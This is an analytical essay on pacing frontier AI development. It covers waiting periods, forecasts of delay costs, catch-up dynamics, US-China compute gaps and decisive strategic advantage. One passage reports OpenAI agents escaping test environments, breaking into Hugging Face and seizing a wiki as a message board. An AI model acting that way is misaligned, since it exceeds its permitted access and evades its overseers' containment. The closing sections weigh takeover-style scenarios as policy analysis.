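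Amodei's short description leaves open details that affect how much a waiting period slows a company. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes one such rule, under which the developer files a digital fingerprint of a model's weights with an auditor. For a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, the developer may use that version only for safety testing. It may keep training the model during that time, but it must file each later version separately and wait the same number of days before staff may use it.

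*Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes that a model be publicly available for 90 days before it can help build its successor. If a company has paused its launches, as Anthropic has, the 90 days would not begin until it resumed them. Competitors could also learn from the public model during the wait.

### How the AI Futures Project's model works

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo and Lifland. Its simulation, the AI Futures Model, works roughly as follows.

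1. It measures capability by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency.
2. Software efficiency follows a version of the research equation in which research effort combines human labour, AI labour and compute for experiments.
3. As AI gets more capable, it does more of the coding and becomes better at choosing experiments. Both increase research effort.
4. The forecasters decide how much effective compute each milestone requires. They then run the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and report the median date.

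The milestones include an automated coder, a superhuman AI researcher that fully automates AI research, and a "top-expert-dominating AI" that can automate nearly all white-collar work. A company with an automated coder would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The group first used METR's time horizon to decide how much effective compute an automated coder needs. But nobody knows what length of task an AI must complete before it can replace a company's engineers, or whether any length would be enough. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) switched to a measure the group prefers, which is how much AI speeds up engineers. The group estimates how quickly the extra speed doubles, then extends the trend. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.5. One doubling makes them twice as fast,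 two doublings three times as fast, and three doublings five times as fast.

In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Their estimates of the cost of delay therefore apply to a period of rapid acceleration that they think is about to begin.

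### Days lost and days waited

The table compares the length of each delay with how much later the milestone arrives. For the waiting periods, the last column divides the days lost by the length of a single wait, even though the developer waits after every new model.

| Delay | Milestone | Median postponement | Days lost per day of delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks, pretraining only | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | 0.05 to 0.07 | Lifland |
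| 14 days for each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | About 1 | Lifland |
| 14 days for each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 2 | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 days for each model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | 0.7 to 1 | Lifland |
| 60 to 90 days for each model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months | 1.7 to 1.8 | Lifland |
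| 14 days for each model | Superintelligence | 37 days | 2.6 | Gould and Bostock |
| 60 days for each model | Superintelligence | 126 days | 2.1 | Gould and Bostock |

Postponing pretraining slows progress only slightly in the simulation because researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, which the January run can use from the start. Losing two to three days out of 42 is equivalent to doing research 5 to 7 percent more slowly for six weeks.

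Limits on pretraining in general have the same weakness. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree not to train models beyond a certain perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think this would help, but less than other ways of slowing development (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). One problem Pachocki lists is that the proposal does not account for advances outside pretraining.

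Anthropic's postponement probably set the company back by more than the estimated two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the setback. One possible reason is that the standard version of the model multiplies all past training compute by the latest software efficiency, as though each new algorithm also improved models already trained. A company often has to train a new model to benefit from a new algorithm. The estimate also assumes that research continued while the training run was delayed, so it may not count the effect of moving about 100 staff to other work.

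A waiting period costs more because it applies throughout the acceleration. Suppose improvements in AI raise the pace of research by 1 percent a day. A developer that has to use the AI it had 14 days ago works about 14 percent more slowly, and so loses about 0.14 of a day every day. After 100 days the pace has risen about 2.7-fold and the losses add up to 14 days. After 200 days it has risen about 7.4-fold and they add up to 28. If the pace rose twice as fast, the developer would lose twice as much each day but reach the same point in half the time. Approximately, then,

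days lost = length of the wait × ln(pace at the milestone / pace at the start)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Lifland's estimates for the 14-day wait fit a pace that rises about 2.7-fold before AI fully automates research and 7.4-fold before it can do nearly all white-collar work. If AI already makes progress 1.7 times as fast, these figures correspond to roughly 5 and 13 times the pace without AI. The formula overstates the loss when the pace changes a lot within a single wait, which may be why the longer waits in the table cost less per day.

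Häggström added six 14-day waits to get 84 days, three times Lifland's four weeks. Häggström assumed that all progress stops during each wait, whereas the simulated developer keeps working with its older models.

The formula also implies that a waiting period would slow progress very little if AI barely speeds up research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, made a similar point about a stricter rule that would allow AI research only with models at least nine months old. The rule would have its largest effect if progress accelerated quickly, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to object.

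Amodei had hoped that slowing down might delay critical AI capabilities by a year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would fall short of that, since the 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by only about four months. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap on research compute would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year if, from January 2027, a company could use no more than 15 percent of its compute to improve capabilities.

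The cap involves no waiting days, so its delay can't be divided by them, but a rough calculation gives a similar result. The example company in Larsen and Dean's proposal spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research, and the cap would cut that compute by a factor of about 4.3. In the simulation of a sudden loss of compute, a tenfold cut made progress take about six times as long. If the same relationship holds, a 4.3-fold cut would make it take about three times as long. The forum writer ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, cites a median AI Futures prediction of July 2027 for top-expert-dominating AI. The six months of progress from January to that date would then take about a year and a half. This only checks the arithmetic, because the sixfold figure comes from a version of the same model.

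A cap on compute and a waiting period, which requires the use of older models, also slow development at different stages. The AI Futures Project expects the cap to cause most of its delay while AI is relatively weak, and the waiting period to slow progress more when AI is more capable. It would prefer the delay to come late, when the risk is greater and AI could help more with safety research.

### Does a paused developer catch up with the trend?

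In simulations, the effect of a late training run depends on whether the developer catches up after the run starts. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, compares two simplified possibilities. In one, the developer resumes at its old rate after a pause, so a six-week pause makes it six weeks late in reaching every later level of capability. In the other, progress elsewhere raises the level the developer could reach, and the developer catches up with that level once it resumes. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

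How quickly a developer can catch up after a pause depends on whether AI progress comes mostly from compute or from new methods. Suppose someone had trained a model in 2018 with as much compute as GPT-4. If it would have been almost as good as GPT-4, compute matters most, and a developer that has kept its chips can catch up quickly. If it would have been much worse, the methods discovered between 2018 and GPT-4 matter most, and the developer can catch up only if somebody has kept discovering methods and the developer can use them.

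Kaplan's statement that algorithms have driven most recent progress supports the view that methods are important. Anthropic's researchers kept working, and Lifland estimates that the company recovers all but two or three of the 42 days. OpenAI's September halt covered evaluation as well as training, so its researchers also lost some of the results they needed to decide what to try next.

AI Impacts gives several reasons why even a developer with enough chips would not catch up completely. A training run with 10^28 operations would go better if the company had practiced by completing one with 10^27 a year earlier. More capable models also bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, supply data and speed up research. AI tools do much more of the research now than when AI Impacts wrote this, so a developer without its best model loses more today than it would have then.

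Whether developers catch up also affects the safety case for delay. People who oppose pauses sometimes warn of an overhang, in which developers could improve their systems very quickly once a restriction ended. annawang gives this as a reason to restrict the use of new models but not their training, because better algorithms would accumulate during a training delay and then take effect all at once.

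This objection conflicts with the fear that a leader would lose its position by pausing. If the leader quickly caught up to where it would have been, it would lose little of its lead. If it resumed at the old rate, it would lose the full six weeks, but there would be no sudden jump. A pause could still cause both a partial loss of the lead and a smaller jump, and a competitor could gain a temporary advantage before the leader recovered.

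### Could slower development avoid lost time?

Parrack argues that pacing may slow the United States only slightly or not at all, because a company that moves too fast loses time to failures. He compares this to a long race, in which a runner who starts with a sprint may finish later than one who keeps a steady pace. Rao (2026) summarizes the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*.

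Parrack's main evidence comes from events at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and took over a German software wiki to use as a message board. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. It paused in August and September for a total of about 25 days. By Lifland's estimates, a 14-day waiting period would delay the full automation of research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Preventing two pauses like OpenAI's would offset the first delay and almost offset the second, if each pause sets progress back by its full length. A 60- to 90-day wait would have to prevent several times as much disruption to offset the delay it causes.

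It is unclear whether waiting would have prevented these failures. The agents escaped during testing, and the September halt came after a research model accessed the internet. Better containment would address both problems directly, and the security work for which Anthropic postponed its training run might too, but a rule against using finished models to improve later ones would not. OpenAI's partial pauses may also have set progress back by less than 25 days, for the same reason that Anthropic's six weeks may have set it back by only a few. The argument is plausible for delays that companies use to fix specific weaknesses, but one company's bad year is weak evidence that slower development in general loses no time.

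### How far to trust the estimates

Gould and Bostock's results resemble Lifland's, but both analyses used the AI Futures Project's model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland says the estimates for the 60- to 90-day wait are highly uncertain. He also assumes, generously by his own account, that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company that could keep using each slightly better version would lose less time.

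The predicted dates are very sensitive to assumptions about AI's research judgement. ronbodkin's variant of the model separates two skills:

- judging which results from small experiments will hold in large models
- judging whether a better experimental score reflects something useful in the real world

The second skill is harder to train because measuring it takes real-world tests. If both skills improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes, the variant predicts top-expert-dominating AI in June 2027. If real-world judgement improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. Changing this one disputed assumption therefore shifts the milestone by 20 months, far more than any waiting period in the table. The cost of a delay may vary less than the date does, because the formula bases it on how much research speeds up before the milestone, regardless of how long the speedup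 takes.

The estimates also concern when AI reaches a milestone, not the gap between competitors. The postponement equals the time by which one developer trails another only if the two are otherwise identical, only one delays, and neither learns from the other. In the earlier example with r at 1.5, a developer six weeks behind faced a 4.8-fold gap in software efficiency once progress was ten times as fast. If postponing pretraining for six weeks makes a developer only three days late, the gap at that point is about 1.15-fold. If a 14-day waiting period that only one developer observes makes it four weeks late, the gap is about threefold.

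## Can a developer that falls behind catch up?

Kokotajlo's two identical cars stay three seconds apart because nothing helps the second one catch up. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he argues that real AI projects share much of what they learn. He supposes that the leading project discovers 10 percent of its new ideas itself and that the other 90 percent are available to everyone. This sharing acts like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance between them grows slightly, but the second car needs less and less time to cover it.

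Suppose the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year and the follower is 115 ideas behind, or six weeks of progress. Suppose also that each developer makes discoveries at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can use. If the two share nothing, then by the time progress is ten times as fast, the leader is 1,150 ideas ahead, which is still six weeks of progress at the new pace. If 90 percent of new ideas are public, the lead grows only by a factor of 10^0.1, or 1.26, to 145 ideas, which is about five days of progress at 10,000 ideas a year. If half of new ideas are public, the lead shrinks to about 13 days.

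This result depends on public ideas reaching the follower immediately. If the follower can instead copy everything the leader does after four months, it is never more than four months behind. When software efficiency grows sixfold a year, the leader's software is at most 1.8 times as efficient as the follower's. If progress became ten times as fast, the same four-month delay could leave the leader's software about 390 times as efficient.

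A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that leaks and spying depend on social conditions and might not speed up along with research. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter, but was unsure whether it would outweigh the shrinking of the lead. He thinks spies were more effective in the Industrial Revolution because they had decades to work and a whole economy to steal from. An AI company might have to guard its ideas for only a few months or years.

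### How competitors copy progress

Competitors can reconstruct a good deal from public information. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason before answering, several companies released similar models within months, sometimes using several times less training compute.

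Even a competitor that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to train its own model, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they still have to find out what works despite copying others. If research became ten times as fast, a leader would make almost six years of progress at today's pace in the seven months a follower spent reconstructing its methods. The follower could use its own AI to speed up this work, but only if the leader published something to start from.

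Researchers who change employers take methods with them. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, companies lure away their competitors' top researchers and question them about technical secrets. It gives such leaks as the reason the big American and Chinese companies are within about a year of each other. But new employees know only what their old company had found by the day they left. If AI development were ten times faster, their knowledge would be as out of date after one month as it now is after ten months. Staff moves also tend to favour rich companies. Epoch AI reports that junior researchers earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

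A company that tried to stop these leaks completely would slow itself down. The AI Futures Project expects that many researchers would quit if their employer moved them to a secure military base and banned phones.

Training on a rival's outputs probably helps followers more than either of these. Epoch AI estimates that this can cut the compute needed for a broadly capable model several-fold, though the evidence is patchy. It also requires little data. About 4 billion tokens (word fragments) were enough to transfer reasoning ability from DeepSeek-R1 to other models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its interactions with Claude.

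Models trained on another model's outputs perform worse than the original, especially when they are small. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent. Epoch AI says developers probably still need to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

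Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese companies of creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models. It says they also use these models as tools in their own AI research, which lets a follower use the leader's AI labour without copying. Anthropic sells such models and campaigns for tighter controls, so it has an interest in stressing how much its competitors take. Neither practice works with models the leader keeps for its own use.

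A developer that has fallen behind could steal the leader's model weights. However quickly the leader built the model, the thief gets the finished version and can use it to help develop the next one. Parrack warns that the leading laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a state. After a theft, the follower trails only by the progress the leader has made since the stolen version. To stay that close, it must either steal again or do research as fast as the leader, and its research speed depends on its compute. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals both weights and algorithmic secrets but remains three to six months behind because it has fewer chips.

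### How far apart developers are now

The leading American developers are close together and can change places quickly. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a release in February 2025 moved Anthropic from about seven months behind the trend of the best models to about one month behind. xAI went from more than 11 months behind in April 2025 to one month behind in July. But large resources do not guarantee that a developer will recover. Meta fell from five months behind in July 2024 to more than 19 in February 2026.

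Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes a competing index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores on it had followed almost the same path up to July 2026. Their flagship models at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, came out 30 days apart.

These comparisons use public release dates, which can hide weeks of a developer's lead. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but its employees had access to a version from February 24. That six-week gap is as long as Anthropic's postponement of its training run.

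Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used its own set of benchmarks and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which seemed to close much of the gap. scaling01 put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index but only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's. scaling01 trusts the first index more because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. The second gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. The gap also varies with the ability tested. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than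 the newest leading models at hacking tasks.

All these figures measure how long ago an American model first reached the level that a Chinese one has now. To estimate the clock-time lead instead, scaling01 extended the trends on Epoch AI's index and calculated that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch. This estimate is about twice the backward-looking gap, partly because the Chinese scores were rising more slowly than the American ones.

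Reports that China has almost caught up mostly use percentages. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent and called this the lowest on record, although Stanford's figure for March was lower. The three sources evidently measure different things, and a percentage gap in test scores does not show how many months of work separate two developers.

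By December the gap between the best American and Chinese models had widened again. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that no Chinese model remained in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index. The best, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, compared with a gap of 4 points in January. Part of the increase comes from changes to the index, which now gives 60 percent of its weight to non-public questions and 55 percent to complex agent tasks. But new models also raised the best American score by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1 in little more than a month, which widened the gap from 12 points to 18.

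The gap measured in months shows no lasting trend. It was about eight months in April and about five in July. In November, Dan Wang estimated it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, but didn't tie the estimate to a particular index. scaling01 suspected in July that China had seemed to catch up because American companies were holding back their strongest models, and events in the autumn fit that explanation. Models with downloadable weights, many of them Chinese, show a similar pattern. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that these models' lag had grown slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in 2026.

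### What more chips are worth

A follower can make up for less efficient software with proportionally more compute. With the 4.8-fold gap in the earlier example, it would need 4.8 times the leader's compute to run as many AI researchers. This works only if the follower's model can do the same tasks, since a thousand copies of a model that cannot design a good experiment may still be unable to design one.

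To stop the gap from widening, the follower needs much less than that, because it still has easier improvements to find. If c is its compute divided by the leader's, the research equation gives

follower's growth rate / leader's growth rate = c^λ / R^(λ−β)

If λ is 1, β is two thirds and R is 4.8, the two rates are equal when c is 4.8^(1/3), or about 1.7. A follower with more compute than this gains on the leader, while one with less falls further behind, and the compute it would need keeps rising.

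Parrack's October 2026 estimates for Forethought give the United States a 9 to 1 advantage in total AI compute. A leading American laboratory has 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research about 1.9 times as fast, so research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute.

Suppose an American laboratory with this advantage starts level with its Chinese counterpart, stops for six weeks and then resumes. Each week, it covers ground that took the Chinese laboratory 1.9 weeks, while the Chinese laboratory advances by one week. The gap therefore shrinks by 0.9 weeks per week, and the American laboratory catches up in 6/0.9, or about 6.7 weeks. The table applies the same relationship between compute and speed to other cases, with lags measured in weeks of the rival's progress.

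| Compute compared with the rival's | Research speed at equal capability | What happens to a six-week lag |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 3.1 times | Gone after about 3 weeks |
| 3.5 times | 1.9 times | Gone after about 6.7 weeks |
| 2 times | 1.4 times | Gone after about 14 weeks |
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | Gone after about 26 weeks |
| Equal | Equal | Stays at six weeks |
| Half | 0.7 times | Grows to over 21 weeks in a year |
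| 1/3.5 | 0.53 times | Grows to about 31 weeks in a year |

Catching up takes the same time when progress accelerates, as long as both developers move along the same curve and the one behind moves 1.9 times as fast. The capability gap can still widen before it closes, and a rival close enough to the curve's vertical asymptote would reach it before the other developer caught up. With r at 1.5 and progress ten times as fast, the rival would reach the asymptote in 8.7 weeks, so a recovery of 6.7 weeks would finish only two weeks earlier.

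Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, argues the opposite in *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026). He warns of "losing a lead that is never recoverable" to a rival whose AI keeps improving itself. This would be true of a follower that had no more compute than the leader and could not copy it, but an American laboratory with several times its Chinese rival's compute could regain its lead after stopping for a few weeks.

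A developer with less compute has poor prospects of catching up, whatever the value of r. If r is 1 or more, the capability gap grows without limit for as long as the equation holds. If r is 0.75 and λ is 1, efficiency eventually becomes proportional to the cube of compute, so a developer with half as many chips ends up with an eighth of the leader's efficiency. Diminishing returns reduce the effect of a past interruption over time, but a permanent shortage of chips still leaves a lasting gap.

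According to Parrack, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers as China, of similar quality, even if its extra compute failed to speed up research. If China put half its compute into research and an American laboratory matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for other uses as China would.

The prices of current models suggest that the American advantage in AI labour may be even larger than in chips. Huxiu's article gives an average cost per task of $5.08 for Zhipu's GLM-5.4 and $1.01 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which also scores 15 points higher. Prices include profit margins, so they only roughly indicate how much computing each model needs.

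### Could China overcome its shortage of compute?

Parrack's figure of 3.5 to 1 compares single companies, so the advantage would shrink if China pooled its chips and the United States did not. The AI Futures Project built its scenario on this possibility. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15 percent. In the scenario, China gathers 10 percent of the world's compute in one national project, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent.

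The American leader would then have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as its rival. According to the table, it would need 14 to 26 weeks, instead of 6.7, to recover from a six-week stop. It could still recover from one short pause, but might not recover from a second within half a year.

Parrack's estimates are more favourable to the United States. He argues that even if China put half its compute into research, each leading American laboratory could match that amount with a small fraction of its own. His estimates differ partly because he assumes the United States has nine times as much compute as China, while the AI Futures Project assumes five times. Wang puts the American advantage at roughly seven times, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten times and growing.

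Export controls, which restrict what chips and chipmaking equipment China can buy, could also fail. Chinese companies have several ways round them:

- They can rent chips abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Tencent had agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. American law allowed such deals at the time, in May.
- They can smuggle them. Anthropic cites a case in which prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.
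- The American government can decide to sell to them. In December 2025 it announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to Chinese customers. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, object that the rules try to keep China's chips a generation behind, when they should protect the American lead in total compute.

China is unlikely to close the gap soon with its own chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed very high output from Huawei, China's main AI chip company, and still found that Huawei's chips would provide only 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. But CEPA, a policy institute, argues that export controls will not hold China back indefinitely and expects it to reach advanced AI within a few years.

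Both could be right, and which matters more depends on when the software feedback loop begins. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, Chinese factories will have little time to catch up. The same group accepts that China would be in a strong position if this happened in the 2030s. For now, the restrictions seem to be having more effect. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

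Better ideas could also make up for fewer chips. Epoch AI notes that only original innovation would let a developer with little compute overtake the leaders, because copying can at most bring it level. Scarcity may push such developers towards efficient methods, but they can run fewer experiments, and companies with plenty of compute developed most notable innovations, including reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that innovation, copying and distillation together probably cannot make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. It adds that AI that speeds up research could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

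The AI Futures Project doubts that talent would help China much either. It says China might eventually have two to four times as many talented researchers, and compares this with a simulation in which AI increases research talent 1,000-fold but speeds up progress only 25-fold. But if each doubling of talent contributed equally to that 25-fold gain, four times the talent would make research about 1.9 times as fast, which is as much as Parrack expects from an American laboratory's extra chips. A stronger reason for doubt is that human talent will matter less once AI does most of the research.

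### When followers converge, hold their distance or lose ground

Each week, a follower makes some progress through its own work and some by copying the leader. It narrows the gap if it makes more total progress than the leader does that week, and falls further behind if it makes less.

By Parrack's figures, a Chinese laboratory working alone would make about 0.53 weeks of progress for every week that a leading American laboratory made. Yet the Chinese lag has stayed between four and 14 months since 2023, without growing steadily. To keep the lag from growing, a Chinese laboratory would have to get the other 0.47 weeks, nearly half its progress, from outside. This calculation is rough, because the compute ratio has changed over the years and AI did little of the research in most of them. But it suggests that Chinese laboratories may depend heavily on copying to avoid falling further behind.

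If copying gave the same laboratory only a quarter of a week of progress for every week the leader advanced, it would fall about 12 weeks further behind each year. That could happen if American companies waited longer to release their best models and protected their methods better. The laboratory could reverse the loss by stealing the weights of a leading model, but it would immediately start falling behind again.

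Leading American companies have more similar amounts of compute than American and Chinese companies do, so one that pauses alone for six weeks cannot expect to catch up with the others through faster research. It can catch up by learning from them, as these companies do now, but it will have less to learn from if they accelerate in secret. An American company would therefore find it harder to recover from a pause of a few weeks against secretive American competitors than against a Chinese competitor with far fewer chips.

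## When would a capability gap become decisive?

A developer can have a lead that its competitor cannot close without dominating that competitor. Forethought uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of a decisive strategic advantage: technological and other advantages great enough to achieve "complete world domination".

### From software to power

In the earlier example with r at 1.5, a six-week delay eventually let the leader run 4.8 times as many AI workers as the follower on equal chips. How much more the leader could produce depends on how much of the economy's work AI does. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research institute RAND, uses a standard formula:

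output = K^0.3 × (X × L)^0.7

Suppose two countries have the same population, technology and capital, such as machines and buildings, and that labour is human and AI work added together. If each population supplies 1 unit of labour and the follower's AI does a tenth as much work as its people, the follower has 1.1 units. The leader, whose AI does 4.8 times as much work as the follower's, has 1.48 units and produces only 23 percent more. If the follower's AI did ten times as much work as its people, the same gap in AI would let the leader produce 2.8 times as much. A large software gap therefore makes a large difference to output only after AI has taken over most work, including physical work.

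Whether a capability gap is decisive also depends on whom the leader has to dominate. A company far ahead of its competitors would still be subject to a government that can tax it, regulate it or take it over. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as accepting that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, but not that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replies that a company would not have to fight its government if it could gain control of it through AI-assisted lobbying and activism.

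### Does the required lead shrink?

Kokotajlo argues that in the industrial era, a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. If AI speeds up progress to 10 to 100 times the industrial-era rate, he reasons, a lead of 3 years to 0.3 years (about 16 weeks) should be enough.

He bases the 30-year figure on comparisons between armed forces from different periods. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A fighter plane could keep shooting down planes built 30 years earlier until it ran out of ammunition. On a scale like chess's Elo ratings, where a 400-point advantage means winning about 90 percent of games, he rates Germany in 1939 about 400 points above the entire world in 1910. He adds that small, technologically advanced nations often defeated much larger empires in colonial wars.

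Even if Kokotajlo is right, a lead of a few weeks is too short to be decisive. Six weeks would equal 11.5 years of industrial-era progress at 100 times the industrial pace, and about 14 months at 10 times that pace. For six weeks to equal 30 years, progress would have to be about 260 times the industrial pace.

The historical analogy is also weak, because most of the comparisons are imaginary. Kokotajlo acknowledges that no great power ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, since several nations always shared the lead and kept one another in check. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled it out. The colonial wars are real examples, but the two sides differed in much more than the age of their weapons.

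The comparisons also involve weapons that had already been built. Germany had spent years building the tanks and planes it had in 1939, whereas a developer that has just pulled ahead in software may have only designs for new weapons. Faster research would shorten the required lead proportionally only if production sped up just as much.

Kokotajlo notes that the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build an atomic bomb, despite having spies in the Manhattan Project. The United States did not take over the world in that time. This may have been a choice, so the example does not refute his argument, but it does not support the argument either.

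Kokotajlo kept this part of his argument when he corrected the rest, but he told a reader that the range of 0.3 to 3 years was a guess. He had no data showing that the required lead had fallen in step with the rate of new ideas, though he would have liked some.

### Six months behind in *AI 2027*

In an article for Forethought, Tom Davidson considers an economic route to dominance, in which a country outgrows all the others without attacking them. He argues that the country would first need more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, but its share could reach about 70 percent if AI raised it as much as the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's. Davidson thinks the leading country could then outgrow the rest only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others copying its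 technology.

Kokotajlo disagreed in the comments on Forethought's article. He expected copying and spying to stay at human speed while research accelerated. He also expected leaks to stop, because no human would know the secrets of research done entirely by AI. He concluded that even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a long enough head start in the intelligence explosion ("Years definitely, months maybe") and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

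Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since a copier starts with clues. Kokotajlo largely accepted this for countries with equally good AI, but he expected the followers' AI to be much worse. He took his estimate from *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote in which the other companies are three to nine months behind the leader. At one point in it, AI makes the leader's algorithmic progress 100 times as fast as humans alone could. The AI of a project six months behind is then almost a "superhuman coder", which can do the best human programmer's job faster and cheaply, but it does not yet match the best human researchers. Later in the scenario, as Kokotajlo reads it, the leader's speed-up is still about 100 times that of a project six months behind.

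The gap is smaller at the earlier point. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives a speed-up of 5 for the superhuman coder, so the leader would do research a little over 20 times as fast as the follower. Kokotajlo described the later, hundredfold figure as "eyeballing". In December 2025, his group also replaced the model behind the scenario. According to AI Futures (2025), the new model gave a later date for fully automated coding, largely because it used a smaller AI speed-up of research before then. The group has since moved its forecasts much earlier again, but the hundredfold figure still comes from a 2025 scenario.

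A delay of a few weeks would produce a much smaller difference than a six-month delay. If the hundredfold difference in research speed built up at a constant exponential rate over six months, a six-week delay would produce about a 2.9-fold difference. Davidson estimated that six months in such a scenario might mean a millionfold difference in effective compute, which he thought might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers who were also much smarter and thought four times as fast. At a constant exponential rate, six weeks would still mean a large difference in effective compute, about 24-fold.

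Kokotajlo also gave up one of his examples. He had imagined Israel with 5 percent of the world's compute and a six-month lead over the United States, then decided that the United States would catch up fairly quickly because it had more than ten times as much compute. Davidson conceded that a German company relying on Chinese AI that was six months behind might well copy American products too slowly. But he expected Germany to have almost equally good AI once software progress ran out, and thought it might then catch up if transforming the physical economy took many more years.

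### The window before followers arrive

Once the leader's software is as good as its chips allow, the leader needs more or better chips to improve further, while followers can still improve their software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a "bumpy" scenario in which software rapidly improves about 1,000-fold before slowing, and slower growth driven by hardware comes later.

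Suppose that, in the example with r at 1.5, software progress abruptly hits a ceiling at that point. The leader reaches it with the 4.8-fold gap in software efficiency, and the follower reaches it six weeks later. The table shows how long the leader has a gap of each size.

| Leader's efficiency compared with the follower's | How long the gap is at least this large |
|---|---|
| 2 times | About 18 weeks |
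| 3 times | About 7 weeks |
| 4 times | A little over 2 weeks |

If the leader needs more than six weeks to carry out a plan, an otherwise identical follower can respond with AI as good as the AI that made the plan. The leader may have better AI by then, unless it had already reached the ceiling.

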